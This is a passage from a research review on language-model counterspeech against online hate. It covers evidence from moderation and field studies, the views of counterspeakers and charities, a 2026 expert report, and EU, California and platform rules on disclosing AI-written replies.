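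The closest later evidence concerns removal notices rather than conversations. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit in *Who, Why, and How*. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator. This is not a fair test of bots against people, because over half of the bots' notices concerned account problems, such as an account being too new, and only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content. But the difference appeared in every category of violation.

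Compliance was lowest for violations involving harmful or illegal content, and longer explanations were more strongly associated with further violations in those cases than in cases of account problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that wording can stop some of these users from posting but can't easily change how they behave. That fits the results of the chatbot experiment, but their study is observational, and users can't converse with a notice as they can with a chatbot.

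Foote and colleagues also propose having chatbots mediate between offenders and the people they hurt. Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, built a simpler bot of this kind for the chat platform Discord. When a moderator mutes someone, the bot asks the victim whether they would like an apology. If the offender writes one and both the moderator and the victim accept it, the moderator can lift the mute. Six moderators installed the bot for four weeks, but only two found a suitable case. Doan and Seering did not measure whether the offenders behaved better afterwards. Some of the moderators they interviewed doubted that the bot would work in the most toxic gaming communities, where members might treat an apology as a joke.

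## What counterspeakers, affected groups and experts say about using these systems

Researchers have used interviews, surveys, focus groups and an expert workshop to study whether people who answer or suffer online hate would want a model's help. These methods can show what people need, fear and would accept, but not whether a reply reduces toxicity, because nobody sends a reply in these studies. Experiments can show how a reply affects a thread or the person it answers. For example, experts widely recommend appeals to empathy, but in Bär and colleagues' experiment such appeals seemed to make people less likely to delete their posts.

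### What counterspeakers want help with

Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, interviewed ten people who had regularly answered hate online for two to ten years and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users. Of the 330 who had seen hate speech, 73% had at some point stayed silent because they thought a reply would have no impact. Fear of angry or threatening responses had stopped 31%, not knowing what to say 22%, lack of time 21%, and not knowing how to say it 17%.

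A system that writes replies mainly saves people time and helps them with wording. It doesn't show them whether a reply will achieve anything, which was by far the most common doubt, and it doesn't protect them from retaliation if they post under their own names. Better evidence about which replies work might encourage more people to speak up than improving the drafts would.

Respondents most liked help with facts. Two-thirds liked the idea of a bot that replies with relevant facts, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts to the writer would be useful. This is a point in favour of retrieval systems such as Damo and colleagues'.

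The experienced counterspeakers were more protective of their role than the survey respondents, some of whom wanted full automation. Several were happy for software to find hateful posts but wanted to control everything after that. They also had more to lose, since some had built an audience that trusted them. One said that a reply "loses all credibility" if people work out that a bot wrote it. Another feared that automated counterspeech would end up like online petitions, which became so common that people signed one and felt they had done enough.

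Almost all the survey respondents lived in the United States and 83% were white, so the survey is poor evidence about the groups most often targeted by hate speech. The answers date from mid-2023, so complaints that models aren't funny or clever may be out of date. The objection to letting a machine speak for one's conscience would still apply if models wrote better.

### What charities ask for and researchers leave out

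Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, reviewed 74 computer science publications on counterspeech. They found only ten that had at least consulted people with a stake in the problem, such as staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In 26, the researchers or other academics labelled or judged the counterspeech. Nearly half the publications reused existing data, and two-thirds of those relied on the CONAN collections, which NGO staff helped create between 2019 and 2022. Newer models may have been trained on the replies in these collections, which would inflate their test scores.

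Dinkar and colleagues also held focus groups with five British charities that work on online gender-based violence. The participants, who included young survivors, looked at real hateful posts, mostly from X, and discussed how to respond.

The charities differed most from researchers in what they wanted to know first. They asked how old the post was, how many people had seen and shared it, how many followers its author had, and how well the author seemed to know the target. Depending on the answers, they might not reply at all, since a reply to an old post can bring it new attention. Researchers usually fill the context C in the formula r = G(m, C) with text, such as earlier messages. The common datasets contain none of the information the charities asked for, and about 43% of the publications don't mention which group the hate speech attacks.

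Two charities also chose their tone according to the poster's reach. They favoured sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, but a gentler approach for a young person at risk of radicalisation, such as asking "What if this was your sister?" A system trained to minimise toxicity would be poor at writing the sarcastic reply. This may not matter much if the aim is to influence the recipient, because Hangartner and colleagues found that humour had no significant effect on the people who received it. But a charity that mocks a famous misogynist may be trying to reach his followers, and that experiment did not measure the effect on an audience.

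Different kinds of abuse also call for different responses. When many users attack one person at once, many quick replies may help more than one excellent reply. Two charities said that in small communities, attackers often know the woman they are abusing and spread lies or private images to isolate her. A well-written public reply won't help her much if she needs legal advice or a helpline. Dinkar and colleagues therefore recommend that systems take account of the type of abuse, check for illegal content and offer sources of support. They did not test whether replies written this way work better. Charities that deal with racism or religious hatred might also have other priorities.

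### The 2026 expert report

*The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), published by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, grew out of a workshop in Munich in early 2025 with 18 experts in social science, law and computer science, and four practitioners from counterspeech organisations and the technology industry. The participants revised the text until all the co-authors agreed with it, so it reflects their shared views well but reveals little about their disagreements. Two of the report's authors also helped to write Mun and colleagues' study, which the report draws on heavily, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

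The experts also worry about harms beyond bad replies. Hate speech detectors can misclassify minority dialects, and an authoritarian government could use them to find dissidents. Attackers can use the same language models to flood counterspeakers with abuse. Even well-meant replies, in large numbers, could drown out real conversations or make people suspect that anyone who disagrees with them is a bot.

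Obermaier and colleagues mainly recommend that AI support human counterspeakers, not replace them. They propose that models help with logical arguments and calm wording while people provide empathy and solidarity. They cite research in which people rated text as less empathic when AI had written it or helped to write it. The field evidence for this division is weak, since the fixed appeals to empathy in Bär and colleagues' experiment also reduced deletions. Obermaier and colleagues also report as a finding that replies in that experiment provoked a backlash when they seemed inauthentic, but Bär and colleagues only suggested inauthenticity as an explanation.

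The experts also want lawmakers to agree on clearer definitions of hate speech and give civil society organisations a formal role in regulation. They ask developers to involve community managers and regular counterspeakers in evaluating the tools, and to open their models to independent audits. They suggest that users read a draft aloud or imagine sending it to a relative before posting it.

### Automatic posting or drafts for a person

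Supporters of automatic posting cite the volume of hate speech and the need to reply quickly. Some of Mun and colleagues' respondents also wanted a model to speak in their place so they could avoid the backlash. This is a serious argument, because someone who posts a model's draft still has to read the hateful post and face the responses.

People argue for human control because models make mistakes and because a person should be responsible for what is posted. Podolak and colleagues rejected almost a third of GPT-4's drafts. Some people also value the effort of replying themselves. One survey respondent wanted any reply to hate speech "to come from me", as a matter of personal morality. Another liked the idea of being able to blame the AI if something went wrong, which is the loss of responsibility that critics fear. A third respondent predicted that the attacker would get an AI tool too,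 and that the two tools would argue forever.

Drafts seem the better default, but only if people read them properly. Huq and colleagues' participants hardly ever edited the suggestions they sent. Obermaier and colleagues warn that some people may accept suggestions without much thought, and that the extra information could overwhelm others. A charity could reduce both unthinking acceptance of suggestions and the risk of retaliation by having trained staff check the drafts and post them from its own account.

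### Replying for the target, the bystanders or the attacker

One charity suggested that a single reply could shut down the attacker, point the target to support and educate bystanders. These aims can conflict. A reply such as "I recognise that you are angry" might calm the attacker, but the target could take it as sympathy for the attacker. Some charities avoid the problem with strict rules against engaging attackers.

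Dinkar and colleagues emphasize bystanders because research on gender-based violence suggests that bystanders' decisions affect whether people prevent or report abuse. The counterspeakers Mun and colleagues interviewed found several outcomes rewarding, including changing one person's mind and comforting someone upset by the comments.

The field experiments with public replies measured what attackers or other users did afterwards, not whether the target felt supported. A reply that failed by those measures could still have been worth sending. Researchers who want to help targets will have to ask them what they want, and some targets may prefer a private message or no reply.

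### Speaking as a member or as an outsider

People may listen more readily to someone from their own community, and Munger's results with white and black accounts give this idea slight support. The young survivors in Dinkar and colleagues' study debated a similar question about gender. They agreed that a bot should not appear female, because attackers might ignore or belittle it. Some preferred a male persona, which they thought attackers would find more credible, while others wanted a neutral one. A male persona might well work, but it would rely on the prejudice that the reply is supposed to oppose.

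An outsider, such as a labelled bot run by a charity, doesn't misrepresent who is speaking, but community members may dismiss its replies as a lecture.

Replies that pass as members' own can also misrepresent what a community thinks. Suppose that 20 people in a town's forum discuss closing the swimming pool, with 12 in favour and 8 against. If ten invented "locals" politely opposed the closure, there would appear to be a majority of 18 to 12 for keeping the pool open. A toxicity filter would not flag their comments. Bose and colleagues worried about fake comments that make a community look vicious, but calm and relevant fakes may be harder to notice. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* raises the related concern that people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine human opinion.

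Fake accounts can do harm even when the intentions are good. If a charity fills a hostile forum with fake tolerant members, someone from a minority may decide it is safe to post there and then face hostility from the real members.

### Disclosing that a machine wrote the reply

The young survivors all wanted replies to make clear that a machine had written them. Mun and colleagues recommend the same for bots, but find it less clear how much people should disclose when they write with a model's help. Readers may ignore a labelled reply, but they may react worse if they find out later that a machine was involved. An undisclosed bot can also damage trust in human counterspeakers.

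EU law now requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rules have applied since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) include bots on social networks among their examples and state that a single reply can count as an interaction, even if the bot started it. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, which would rule out a bot that poses as an independent local.

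The duty does not cover replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent, though the European Commission warns that the possibility of human review is not enough. Systems built and used only for scientific research are also exempt. The Act may therefore still allow undisclosed field experiments, subject to research ethics and data protection law, but the question of consent remains open.

A separate rule requires organisations to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A reply such as "Please stay civil" probably doesn't need a label, but a bot's public reply with figures on immigration could need one. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed its substance, including its facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity don't have to label their text.

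California's law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It prohibits undisclosed bots only when someone uses them to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A bot that asks people to stop insulting each other would normally be legal without a label. A bill to amend the law, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

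Platforms can be stricter than the law. X's *Developer Agreement* requires developers to get X's approval before deploying AI-generated replies and to label them properly, and it forbids such systems from impersonating humans. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that X now blocks automated replies sent through its programming interface unless the original author has mentioned or quoted the replying account. Manual replies are not restricted. People who post hate speech rarely mention or quote a bot that would criticise them, so a system like Podolak and colleagues' apparently could not reply to them automatically on X today.

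These rules leave a gap where the risk of faking a community is greatest. In the European Union, a charity's bot has to identify itself, but someone who carefully checks 50 model-written replies and posts them by hand under 50 invented names may be exempt from that duty. X forbids using multiple accounts for the same duplicative purpose, but it can enforce that rule only if it discovers that one person runs all 50 accounts.
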